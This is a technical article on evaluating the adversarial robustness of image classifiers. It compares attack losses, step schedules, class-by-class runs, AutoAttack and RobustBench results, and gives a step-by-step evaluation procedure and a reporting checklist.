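Carmon2019 is a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, and Ma and colleagues list it as RST. It classifies 89.69% of unaltered images correctly. In the table, the first five results come from Antoniou and colleagues and the last two from Ma and colleagues. Each gain is relative to the row above, and the computation figures are for an image that is still classified correctly after the attack.

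| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Gain per 100 extra evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 62.09 | | |
| PGD, margin | 100 | 60.86 | 1.23 | No extra cost |
| Loss switching, three losses | 100 | 59.97 | 0.89 | No extra cost |
| The same with MD's step schedule | 100 | 59.72 | 0.25 | No extra cost |
| The same with five restarts | 500 | 59.67 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
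| Multi-targeted MD | 900 | 59.55 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus Square | 59.56 | −0.01 | None |

Gain per unit of computation is an established criterion for choosing attacks. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) build an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that gains the most per iteration it runs.

On this model, changing the losses and the step schedule lowers robust accuracy by 2.37 points with no extra gradient evaluations. Adding 800 evaluations lowers it by only another 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 test images.

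Even that last gain is uncertain, because it compares results from two papers. On this network, the two groups measured 59.77% and 59.83% for single-run MD, and 60.88% and 60.67% for Auto-PGD on DLR. A difference of 0.12 points between the papers could therefore come from random starts or settings. Within Ma and colleagues' results, going from MD to multi-targeted MD gained 0.22 points, or about 0.03 per 100 extra evaluations if MD used a single run.

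Seventeen images are far too few to change a judgement about whether the defence works. But neighbouring models on the leaderboard often differ by less than 0.1 points, so an evaluator who wants to rank them needs the attacks that take more computation.

### A model on which a single loss fails

Sense, one of the four defences with suspected imbalanced gradients, looks almost as robust as Carmon2019 under PGD. All the figures in this table come from Ma and colleagues.

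| Attack | Carmon2019 (%) | Sense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61.99 | 60.61 |
| MD | 59.77 | 39.91 |
| Multi-targeted MD | 59.55 | 34.87 |
| AutoAttack | 59.56 | 34.19 |

The two models' robust accuracy estimates differ by 1.4 points under PGD and 25 points under AutoAttack. On Sense, MD lowers the estimate by 20.7 points compared with PGD, with no more steps per run. Splitting by class lowers it by another 5.04 points for 800 extra evaluations, or 0.63 points per 100 evaluations, which is more than 20 times the rate on Carmon2019. AutoAttack lowers it by a further 0.68 points. The 100 restarts of 400 steps described earlier lowered the PGD estimate for Sense by only 1.35 points, or about 0.003 points per 100 evaluations.

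Splitting the loss helps most when the single loss steers the attack in the wrong direction on many images. In that case, more computation on the same loss helps very little. On a model where the single loss works reasonably well, splitting finds a small number of remaining errors, and a 100-step attack, which takes little computation, finds most of them.

The gap between PGD and MD also gives some indication of how much class-by-class runs will add. Both the gap and the gain from these runs were large on the four defences with suspected imbalance. Ma and colleagues' tables include 14 other CIFAR-10 models whose rows have no obvious errors. On these, the gap was between 0.6 and 4.3 points, and splitting by class gained less than one point on all but UAT, another network trained with unlabelled images. UAT's accuracy was 58.44% under MD and 56.19% under multi-targeted MD, so a small gap does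 not guarantee that class-by-class runs are unnecessary.

### Separating the loss from step size, restarts and starting point

Attacks that introduce a new loss usually change the step sizes too, and often the restarts or starting points. In the comparison of PGD with MD on Sense, for example, PGD used a constant step of 0.8/255 and five restarts, while MD used steps that shrink from 16/255. The 20.7-point difference is therefore the combined effect of the new loss and everything else that changed.

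Antoniou and colleagues' main experiment isolates the loss, because every attack in it has the same starting point, step size and number of steps. Their other experiments change one or two things at a time, so it is possible to divide up the whole improvement on Carmon2019:

| Change | What else changes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to margin | Nothing | 1.23 |
| Two separate runs of 50 steps, one on each loss | Length of each run | 0.68 |
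| Second run continues from the end of the first | Starting point of the second stage | 0.18 |
| DLR added as a third stage | Length of each stage | 0.03 |
| MD's step schedule | Nothing | 0.25 |
| Five restarts | Random starts replace the unaltered image | 0.05 |

The gains add up to 2.42 points, the difference between 62.09% and 59.67%. The individual gains would be somewhat different if the changes were made in another order, since a better schedule might help a poor loss more than a good one. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which adapts its step size, offers a rough check on the schedule's gain. It left 61.74%, 0.35 points below ordinary PGD on the same loss. This is close to the 0.25 points that the schedule gained after switching, although Auto-PGD also adds momentum and a random start.

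Carmon2019 is fairly typical of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Switching between three losses gained an average of 1.09 points over the best single loss across these models. MD's schedule gained another 0.15 points, and five restarts gained 0.09 but used five times the computation. On ordinary robust models, the choice of losses matters several times as much as the schedule, and restarts matter least.

No published experiment divides the gain on Sense this way. The closest is Ma and colleagues' SPSA experiment, in which MD's losses alone lowered robust accuracy on Sense by about 11 points. Their contribution when the attack has gradients is unknown, because large steps may make a good loss more effective.

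The starting point is the hardest factor to isolate. Antoniou and colleagues changed it together with the number of restarts, and output diversified initialisation also changes the loss. To attribute a gain to a new loss, an evaluator should run the old loss with the same step schedule, number of steps and starting points, fixing the random seed to keep the starting points the same.

### A study of 576 attacks

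In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues combined four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three measures of perturbation size and four optimisers, each with and without a random start and with and without a change of variables that keeps pixels in the valid range. This produced 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

They ran the attacks on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware, against ordinary and adversarially trained neural networks. They defined an attack's cost as the size of its perturbation plus θ times its running time, with θ between 0 and 2. For each attack, they plotted accuracy against cost and measured the area between this curve and the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each cost, so a smaller area means a better attack. No attack was best at every cost.

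To find out which parts mattered, they tested 1,690 hypotheses of the form "this loss is better than that one on this dataset". On ordinary networks, the most successful loss was the one they call "no loss", which uses only the true class's logit and is therefore the −z_y term of the margin loss. It won 224 of the 472 significant comparisons between losses, while cross-entropy won 161. On these networks, one term was often at least as good an objective as a complete loss.

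Adversarial training changed the ranking. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, attacks with cross-entropy beat otherwise identical attacks with DLR in 96% of pairs, compared with about 51% on the ordinary network. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well because the network's developers also used it to generate the attacks for training.

This seems to contradict Antoniou and colleagues, who found DLR stronger than cross-entropy on 11 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 models. The training method may explain the difference. Sheatsley and colleagues used standard adversarial training, and cross-entropy also beat DLR on the Engstrom2019 model, which was trained the same way. Another possible explanation is that Sheatsley and colleagues tested each loss in 144 attacks, many with unusual optimisers or gradient weightings. A loss can do well in such a test because it still works when combined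 with poorly chosen components, even if it is weaker in a well-designed attack.

The study is less informative about the margin loss. It uses the Carlini-Wagner version, which includes the size of the perturbation and stops rewarding the attack once the image is misclassified. None of the 576 attacks changes its loss during a run or targets the wrong classes one at a time. But the study gives a strong reason to test losses on the kind of model being evaluated, because in one setting on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on the robust one.

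### Attacks with the same budget

AttackBench compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. Cinà and colleagues report a total of 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650. Each attack may make up to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 gradient evaluations.

The benchmark scores each attack over the whole range of perturbation bounds. A plot of robust accuracy against the bound encloses a smaller area when the attack is stronger. If A is the area for one attack, A* is the area for the best result of any attack on each image, and B is the network's ordinary accuracy times the bound at which A* reaches zero accuracy, the score is

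optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%. PGD and similar attacks use one bound at a time, so the benchmark runs them at ten bounds for each image and divides the budget among those runs.

With a budget this tight and a per-pixel limit, splitting by class gave no consistent advantage on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and its class-by-class version scored 97.6%, but when Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the ordinary version scored 98.5% and the class-by-class version scored 97.7%. On ImageNet, the class-by-class version scored higher, at 99.2% against 97.0%.

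Extra restarts seriously hurt the version of Auto-PGD in the ART software library, which scored only 77.5% on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues found that this version makes five restarts by default, while the original makes one. A single bound can then take 500 gradient evaluations, so the budget can run out after two of the ten bounds. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports the case for shrinking steps.

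Differences in loss probably don't explain most of the gap between two versions of Auto-PGD on ImageNet in AttackBench. The original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the first uses cross-entropy and the second uses DLR. However, Antoniou and colleagues attacked networks from the projects behind two of the benchmark's three robust ImageNet models. With everything but the loss held fixed, cross-entropy and DLR gave robust accuracies within two points of each other on those networks. The two versions of Auto-PGD also had similar scores on CIFAR-10. Some other difference, such as the way the code divides its budget, is more likely to be the main cause of the ImageNet gap.

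Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used data to decide how to divide a computation budget. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whatever raises the optimality score most per pass, such as more steps, a restart or a run against a chosen class. They used 17 networks to build the ensembles and 13 others to test them.

For per-pixel limits, the procedure allocated very few passes to runs against chosen classes. With 4,000 passes, it allocated 800 to cross-entropy, 2,400 to DLR and 800 to an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation. Even with 12,000 passes, it allocated only 100 to runs against chosen classes, compared with 4,700 under a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The 4,000-pass ensemble scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 9 of the 13 test networks with a per-pixel limit, and the 12,000-pass ensemble did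 so on 10.

This favours using several whole losses with restarts over class-by-class runs, but only for the goal that Scionis and colleagues set. Their score depends on finding small perturbations at every bound, so breaking a few more images at exactly 8/255 barely raises it. They also did not include MD or loss switching among the attacks their procedure could choose from.

### Temporarily relaxing the perturbation bound

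Pan and colleagues obtained gains of a similar size by changing where the attack may search. Their constraint relaxation attack targets a few leading wrong classes in turn, with 150 steps for each. At a bound of 8/255, the printed algorithm starts with steps of 4/255 and halves them every 30 steps. For the first ten steps in each block of 30, it lets pixels exceed the bound by the current step size, so the first limit is 12/255. It then restores the bound, and for one step it tightens the limit to 4/255 to help the search escape if it is stuck. At every step it also clips a copy of the image to the true bound and tests that copy, so the relaxation cannot produce a false success.

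Throughout a run against one target class t, the algorithm maximises the same loss, L(x, y) − L(x, t), where y is the true class. If L is cross-entropy, this equals the logit difference z_t − z_y. Pan and colleagues say they used the margin loss, which for a correctly classified image gives z_max + z_t − 2z_y, where z_max is the largest logit among the wrong classes. The attack then raises the logit of the leading wrong class as well as that of the target.

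The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, usually by 0.2 points or less. On one network it found every adversarial image that AutoAttack found, plus 18 more. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time.

Pan and colleagues also report that the attack uses 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. These figures are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. On a CIFAR-10 network where 67.55% of images survived, the attack averaged 62 backward passes per image, so the surviving images averaged at most 92 each. But a surviving image should need 150 for the first target class alone. Pan and colleagues mention skipping images that remain far from an error, but only from the second restart onwards. Their code may skip such images sooner, which would usefully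 reduce computation, but an evaluator should count the passes before relying on the published figures.

The relaxation accounts for part of the attack's strength. On six leading models, keeping the bound fixed raised the measured robust accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 points. Even without the relaxation, the attack still targeted wrong classes one at a time with shrinking steps, and it came within 0.09 points of AutoAttack on all six models.

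## Building and judging a full robustness evaluation

No attack described so far is strongest on every kind of model, so a full evaluation runs several and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The standard set is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described in September as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. AutoAttack is dependable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but the leaderboard's record gives less reason to trust it on defences that add a new component to the network.

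### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square. The second and third split the objective by class, with nine target classes each, while the first and fourth accept any wrong class. None of the four splits the margin loss by term or changes its loss during a run. Croce and Hein split FAB because the ordinary version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. They left cross-entropy unsplit because it gave the best results on randomised defences.

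Auto-PGD needs no tuning by the evaluator because it adjusts its own step size at set checkpoints. In a 100-step run, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so a 200-step run searches differently from a 100-step run even within its first 100 steps.

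Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier attacks. This saves computation and gives the right combined result, but the logged successes understate the strength of the later attacks. To compare the four attacks, an evaluator has to run each one on every image, as Croce and Hein did. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of their CIFAR-10 models. The Bilateral network is different from Ma and colleagues'.

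| Model | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Bilateral | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Carmon2019, the other three attacks together break only one image that targeted DLR misses. On Bilateral, the four attacks combined break 184 more images than the strongest single attack, a difference of 1.84 points. On the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, FAB breaks no images and Square, which uses no gradients, does best. Targeted DLR is within 12 points of the best attack on every deterministic model, while each of the other three falls at least 59 points behind on at least one.

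We rarely know how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses, but RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy has a proven lower bound of 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. The network is small, and its developers trained it to be easy to verify, so the result may not carry over to other networks.

### RobustBench and the scores that fell

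RobustBench accepts classifiers that have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. It ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has reached, and also reports their accuracy under AutoAttack. The project invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for one defence, which its documentation describes as complementary to AutoAttack.

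In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a bound of 8/255 listed 98 robust models, none dated 2025 or 2026, with a top score of 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted the same number in July, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leaderboard therefore has no 2025 or 2026 entries whose scores could have fallen, and it doesn't show how well newer defences withstand other attacks.

For 16 of the 98 models, the best known score is lower than AutoAttack's. For 11 of these, the model's developers had also run MultiTargeted, which lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.13 points. AutoAttack already includes class-by-class runs, and adding more lowers the score by roughly this much. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, MALT, which chooses target classes differently, lowered two scores by 0.01 and 0.06 points.

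The largest drop was on k-winners-take-all, from 18.50% to 7.40%, and came from existing attacks: one restart of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 30 of Square. The next four largest drops across the two leaderboards came from attacks that took account of how the defence works. Each of these defences added a component to a network that was already robust. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

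| Base network and added component | Base network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100), MeanSparse | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Every component seemed to add between one and five points under AutoAttack, but under a better attack each network was less robust than the one it was built on. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of a feature around its average, which leaves little gradient for an attack to follow. Auto-PGD got around this with a backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. The neural ODE model misclassified adversarial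 images that Auto-PGD had made for the base network.

Since September 2021, AutoAttack's code has automatically checked for cases where the standard version may not be enough, and the leaderboard has a column for models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. The column marks the neural ODE model and k-winners-take-all but none of the three MeanSparse models, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that AutoAttack worked.

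### The MD ensemble

Ma and colleagues built the MD ensemble as a rival to AutoAttack. It keeps Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and FAB, but replaces targeted DLR with their multi-targeted MD attack and Square with their ordinary MD attack. The ensemble therefore adds term splitting to the class-by-class runs. They compared the two ensembles on 20 CIFAR-10 models, and the results differed by less than 0.1 points on 16 of them. The table shows the other four and the two largest differences in AutoAttack's favour.

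| Model | AutoAttack (%) | MD ensemble (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeaScatter | 36.65 | 36.25 | −0.40 |
| Sense | 34.19 | 33.84 | −0.35 |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 41.51 | 41.34 | −0.17 |
| Bilateral | 36.61 | 36.48 | −0.13 |
| UAT | 56.11 | 56.16 | +0.05 |
| Adv-Interp | 36.46 | 36.55 | +0.09 |

The article reports that the MD ensemble wins on 16 models, but the Adv-Interp difference in its table has the wrong sign. The correct count is 15 wins, three losses and two ties. The four largest gains are all on models that Ma and colleagues had linked to imbalanced gradients, where term splitting should help.

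Ma and colleagues left out Square because they were interested in gradient-based attacks. That is reasonable in a study of imbalance, but omitting Square is risky when testing an unfamiliar defence. Against k-winners-take-all, Square left robust accuracy 12 points lower than any of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks did. Running MD alongside AutoAttack is therefore safer than replacing AutoAttack with the MD ensemble.

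### What a difference of a few images can show

In a test set of 10,000 images, each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a new attack breaks five more images on a given network and the evaluator verifies all five, the network's true robust accuracy on that test set is at least 0.05 points below the earlier estimate, and no statistical test is needed to show this.

It is harder to establish that the new attack is better, because a rerun with other random starts might reverse the order. Nine of Ma and colleagues' models also appear on RobustBench with the same accuracy on unaltered images and the same bound. AutoAttack's two results for each model differ by up to 0.08 points. Most of the MD ensemble's leads are between 0.01 and 0.05 points, which is within that range.

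A fair comparison also needs b, the number of images that only the first attack breaks, and c, the number that only the second breaks. The difference between the attacks is b − c images, with a standard error of about √(b + c). On FeaScatter the difference is 40 images, but the published totals don't give b or c. If the MD ensemble broke 40 images that AutoAttack missed and AutoAttack broke none that the ensemble missed, the standard error is about 6 and the lead is clear. If the numbers were 220 and 180, the standard error is 20 and the lead is only two standard errors.

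A claim about new images of the same kind is less certain. A robust accuracy of 60% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. Two models tested on the same images can be compared a little more precisely than this suggests, because they tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, models 0.1 points apart on a leaderboard may rank in a different order on another test set.

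### A procedure

The order below puts the runs that are quick and informative first. Steps 3 and 4 need only the images that are still unbroken.

1. **Baseline.** Measure accuracy on unaltered images and check it against the developers' figure, since a mismatch usually means that the images or their preprocessing differ. Then run PGD with shrinking steps, or Auto-PGD, for 100 steps on cross-entropy and again on the margin loss. Record whether each image breaks, and at which step.
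2. **Diagnostic tests.** On about 1,000 images, print the gradients and look for zeros, and classify the same image twice to see whether the logits change. Remove the bound, which should bring accuracy to zero. Plot accuracy against the bound, double the number of steps, and run Square on every image. Attack z_max and −z_y separately.
3. **One split-objective attack.** Run MD with two restarts, so that it tries both terms. If the network mixes several classifiers, add a run that switches from cross-entropy to the margin.
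4. **Class-by-class runs.** Attack the nine leading wrong classes with large, shrinking steps. With 100 or more classes, try further targets on a few hundred of the survivors.
5. **AutoAttack.** Run the standard version with no changes, so that the result is comparable with published ones.
6. **An attack designed for the defence.** Find the part of the network that differs from an ordinary one, and work out how it could interfere with the gradient or with the path of the search.

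If the gradients in step 2 are zero or change between passes, step 6 should come immediately afterwards, because splitting the loss does not help when the gradient of every loss is wrong.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives a recent example of the last step. The defence replaces a network's final layer with a rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype, a kind of average feature vector. The prototypes depend partly on the old final layer's predictions for the current batch of images. When one of those predictions flips, the prototypes change abruptly, so the gradient at one step is a poor guide to the next.

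Wang uses Auto-PGD to make adversarial images against two stand-ins for the defended network, then tests those images on the defence itself. One stand-in is the original network with its old final layer. The other uses the old layer's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions, which removes the jumps those predictions cause. Wang also attacks the defence directly with Square. An earlier design that relied entirely on the old layer's predictions seemed robust until attacks on the original network defeated it.

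An evaluator could strengthen this attack by running MD or class-by-class attacks on the same stand-ins, because the choice of loss is separate from getting a usable gradient. The success check also needs some care because the prototypes depend on the whole batch, so an image's prediction can change when the other images in it change.

### Combining results image by image

For each image, the evaluator records whether the network classified it correctly after each attack. Only images it classified correctly every time count towards robust accuracy. In the following example, the network misclassifies image 10 without any attack.

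| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, margin loss | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50 |
| B, loss switching | 1, 3, 8 | 60 |
| C, class by class | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 40 |
| All three | 1 to 8 | 10 |

The best single attack leaves 40% of the images unbroken, but only image 9 survives all three attacks, so the combined estimate of robust accuracy is 10%. Attack B is the weakest, but leaving it out would double the estimate to 20%, because no other attack breaks image 8. An attack's individual strength is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in the set.

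Papers sometimes describe the combination loosely. Wang defines the worst case as the minimum accuracy observed across a set of attacks. Taken literally, this definition gives 40% in this example, four times the correct figure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a related loss of information within a single run, where many software libraries return the result of the last step instead of the best one found.

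Combining results in this way is valid only if all the attacks used the same weights, images and bound. Randomised classifiers need different treatment. If a network mislabels an image one time in ten by chance, at least one of 20 attempts will probably "succeed" without a real adversarial example. Croce and Hein averaged each attack's result on each image over five runs and then took the better attack. They chose each step by averaging 20 gradients computed at the same point.

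### Warning signs and how to respond

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| One loss gives a much lower accuracy than another | Attack each term alone, then run MD and class-by-class attacks |
| Square beats Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Print the gradients, try the logit margin, and look for a component that blocks gradients |
| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps | Start new runs with twice the steps until the fall stops |
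| An attack without a bound leaves survivors | Look for a bug or a missing gradient before running anything else |
| The logits change when the input does not | Average the gradients, and repeat the success check |
| The attack misses planted adversarial examples | Replace the attack, and discard its robust accuracy figure |

Croce and Hein's results show how well the first two signs work. They attacked 28 CIFAR-10 models under a per-pixel bound. On nine of these, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by more than ten points compared with AutoAttack. Targeted DLR beat cross-entropy by more than ten points on eight of the nine, and Square beat cross-entropy on seven. All nine showed at least one of the signs, and none of the other 19 models showed either. The ten-point threshold was chosen with these results in view, so it may not separate new defences as cleanly.

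The same data partly support one of the usual checks for obfuscated gradients, which is whether a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. The gradient-free attack SPSA had not revealed a problem on Adv-Interp and FeaScatter. But Square reduced accuracy on these two models to 66.88% and 59.12%, against 71.40% and 64.42% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so a better gradient-free attack would have exposed the problem. It would not have done so on Sense, where Square was the weaker attack. The check is also less informative on handwritten digits, where Square beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on all nine models.

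The number of misclassified images is a better guide than the loss to whether an attack needs more steps. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon levels off at a poor value of the loss, so a flat loss curve may only mean that the step size is wrong. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images for each of several small clothing-image classifiers. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much the same for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished these networks better. Recording that step also helps in choosing how many steps to run, because an attack that is still causing many new misclassifications in its last ten steps has stopped too soon.

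*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) proposes six automatic checks on an attack. Three concern the network's behaviour: unavailable gradients, unstable predictions, and an attack that fails even with no bound on the perturbation. Two concern the search, which may pass through an adversarial example without returning it or may stop while the loss is still improving. The sixth applies when adversarial images fool a stand-in model but not the real defence. These checks can find many faults in code and optimisation, but an attack that maximises a poorly chosen loss could still pass them all, because its search may correctly reach a peak of that loss.

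Planting an adversarial example tests an attack more directly. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues keep the network's features but replace its final layer with a two-class layer, fitted so that the original image belongs to one class and a known point within the bound belongs to the other. Every image therefore has an adversarial example that a competent attack should find. For 11 of 13 defences, the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed.

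With two classes, however, the test cannot compare most of the attacks discussed here. When there is only one wrong class, signed PGD takes the same steps on cross-entropy and the margin, a class-by-class attack has only one class to target, and DLR is undefined. The test can reveal blocked gradients or a bad step size, but an attack that passes may still choose a poor target class on the original network.

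### Gradient masking in TRADES

These tests are also worth running on models trained with familiar methods. *Auto-ART* summarises a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, which found that TRADES can mask gradients, depending on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight β on the robustness part of its training loss. They proposed adding Gaussian noise to the training images as a remedy.

The problem does not seem to affect the original TRADES network much. Auto-PGD left 55.28% accuracy with cross-entropy and 53.10% with targeted DLR, while Square was weaker and left 59.43%. The finding matters more for papers that train their own TRADES networks with other settings. If the new method is a variant of TRADES, masking could explain part of its apparent gain.

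Li and colleagues diagnose masking with the first-order stationarity condition, which measures how much further the loss could rise within the bound if it kept its present slope. If x is the attack's end point, x_0 the original image and g the gradient at x, the measure for a per-pixel bound is

ε · (sum of |g_i|) − (sum of (x_i − x_0,i) · g_i)

The measure is zero when every pixel with a gradient is already at the edge its gradient points to. A large value means the attack has not converged, but an image can be unsafe even when the value is zero. In the earlier linear example with two wrong classes, a margin attack that ends at x = 1 has a slope of 0.5, so the measure is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though x = −1 is adversarial.

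*Auto-ART* uses this condition to screen configurations before the main attacks, and reports that 92% of those it flags have masked gradients. That figure does not measure how many masked models the screening misses, which an evaluator would need to know before skipping the full attacks.

### Shortened evaluations in 2026 papers

AutoAttack can take days on a large network, so some authors run a reduced version. Wang used a quarter of the test images, reduced the steps to 40 and left out FAB. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images.

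An evaluation can save compute by using a weaker attack, which raises the estimated robust accuracy, or a smaller sample, which can move the estimate either way. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point for 2,500 images and 1.5 points for 1,024.

Both effects may be present in Wang's results. For three CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy under the shortened attack was 71.3%, 58.0% and 74.1%, while RobustBench lists 70.69%, 57.61% and 73.71% for what appear to be the same models. On CIFAR-100, two of the three baselines came out about half a point lower than on RobustBench, which a weaker attack cannot explain. These two baselines also had lower accuracy on unaltered images, so the difference probably comes from the sample.

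Neither effect is large enough to remove the gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points that Wang reports on CIFAR-10 for the new final layer. A better reason for caution is that the defence adds a component to a network that was already robust, and all four such additions in the RobustBench table lost their apparent gains under a better attack. Wang did attack the base network, the approach that defeated the neural ODE model, but nobody else has yet tried to break this defence.

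Torp and colleagues can more easily justify a small sample. They compare methods of protecting the privacy of training data, and find that the better a method prevents an attacker from reconstructing faces, the more vulnerable the network is to adversarial examples. The strongest methods reduce successful reconstructions by around 70 percentage points. Even at the lowest rate they report, 0.31 points of robust accuracy lost for each point of privacy gained, that implies a difference of over 20 points in robust accuracy. A sample of 1,024 images is more than enough to detect a difference that large, but it would be too small to rank two adjacent models on a leaderboard.

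A reader of a shortened evaluation should compare the claimed gain with the sampling error and check whether every model was tested on the same images. A full AutoAttack run on at least one model also helps, because it shows how much the shortened version misses.

### Reporting checklist

- The exact weights, the preprocessing, and the accuracy on unaltered images.
- The perturbation bound and how it measures distance, with confirmation that every success was checked after clipping and rounding.
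- The number of test images and how the evaluator chose them.
- For every attack, the loss, the step sizes, the number of steps and restarts, the starting points, and the version of the code.
- For a class-by-class attack, the number of target classes and the rule for ranking them.
- For MD, which term each restart began with.
- Robust accuracy under each attack on all the images, and the combined figure, counted image by image.
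- The number of images that each attack broke and no other did.
- The result of the unmodified AutoAttack, including any warnings it printed.
- The outcome of each diagnostic test, even when it found nothing.
- A description of the attack designed for the defence, and of the attempts that failed.
- The gradient evaluations and forward passes per image.
- The adversarial images themselves, so that others can verify them with one forward pass each.
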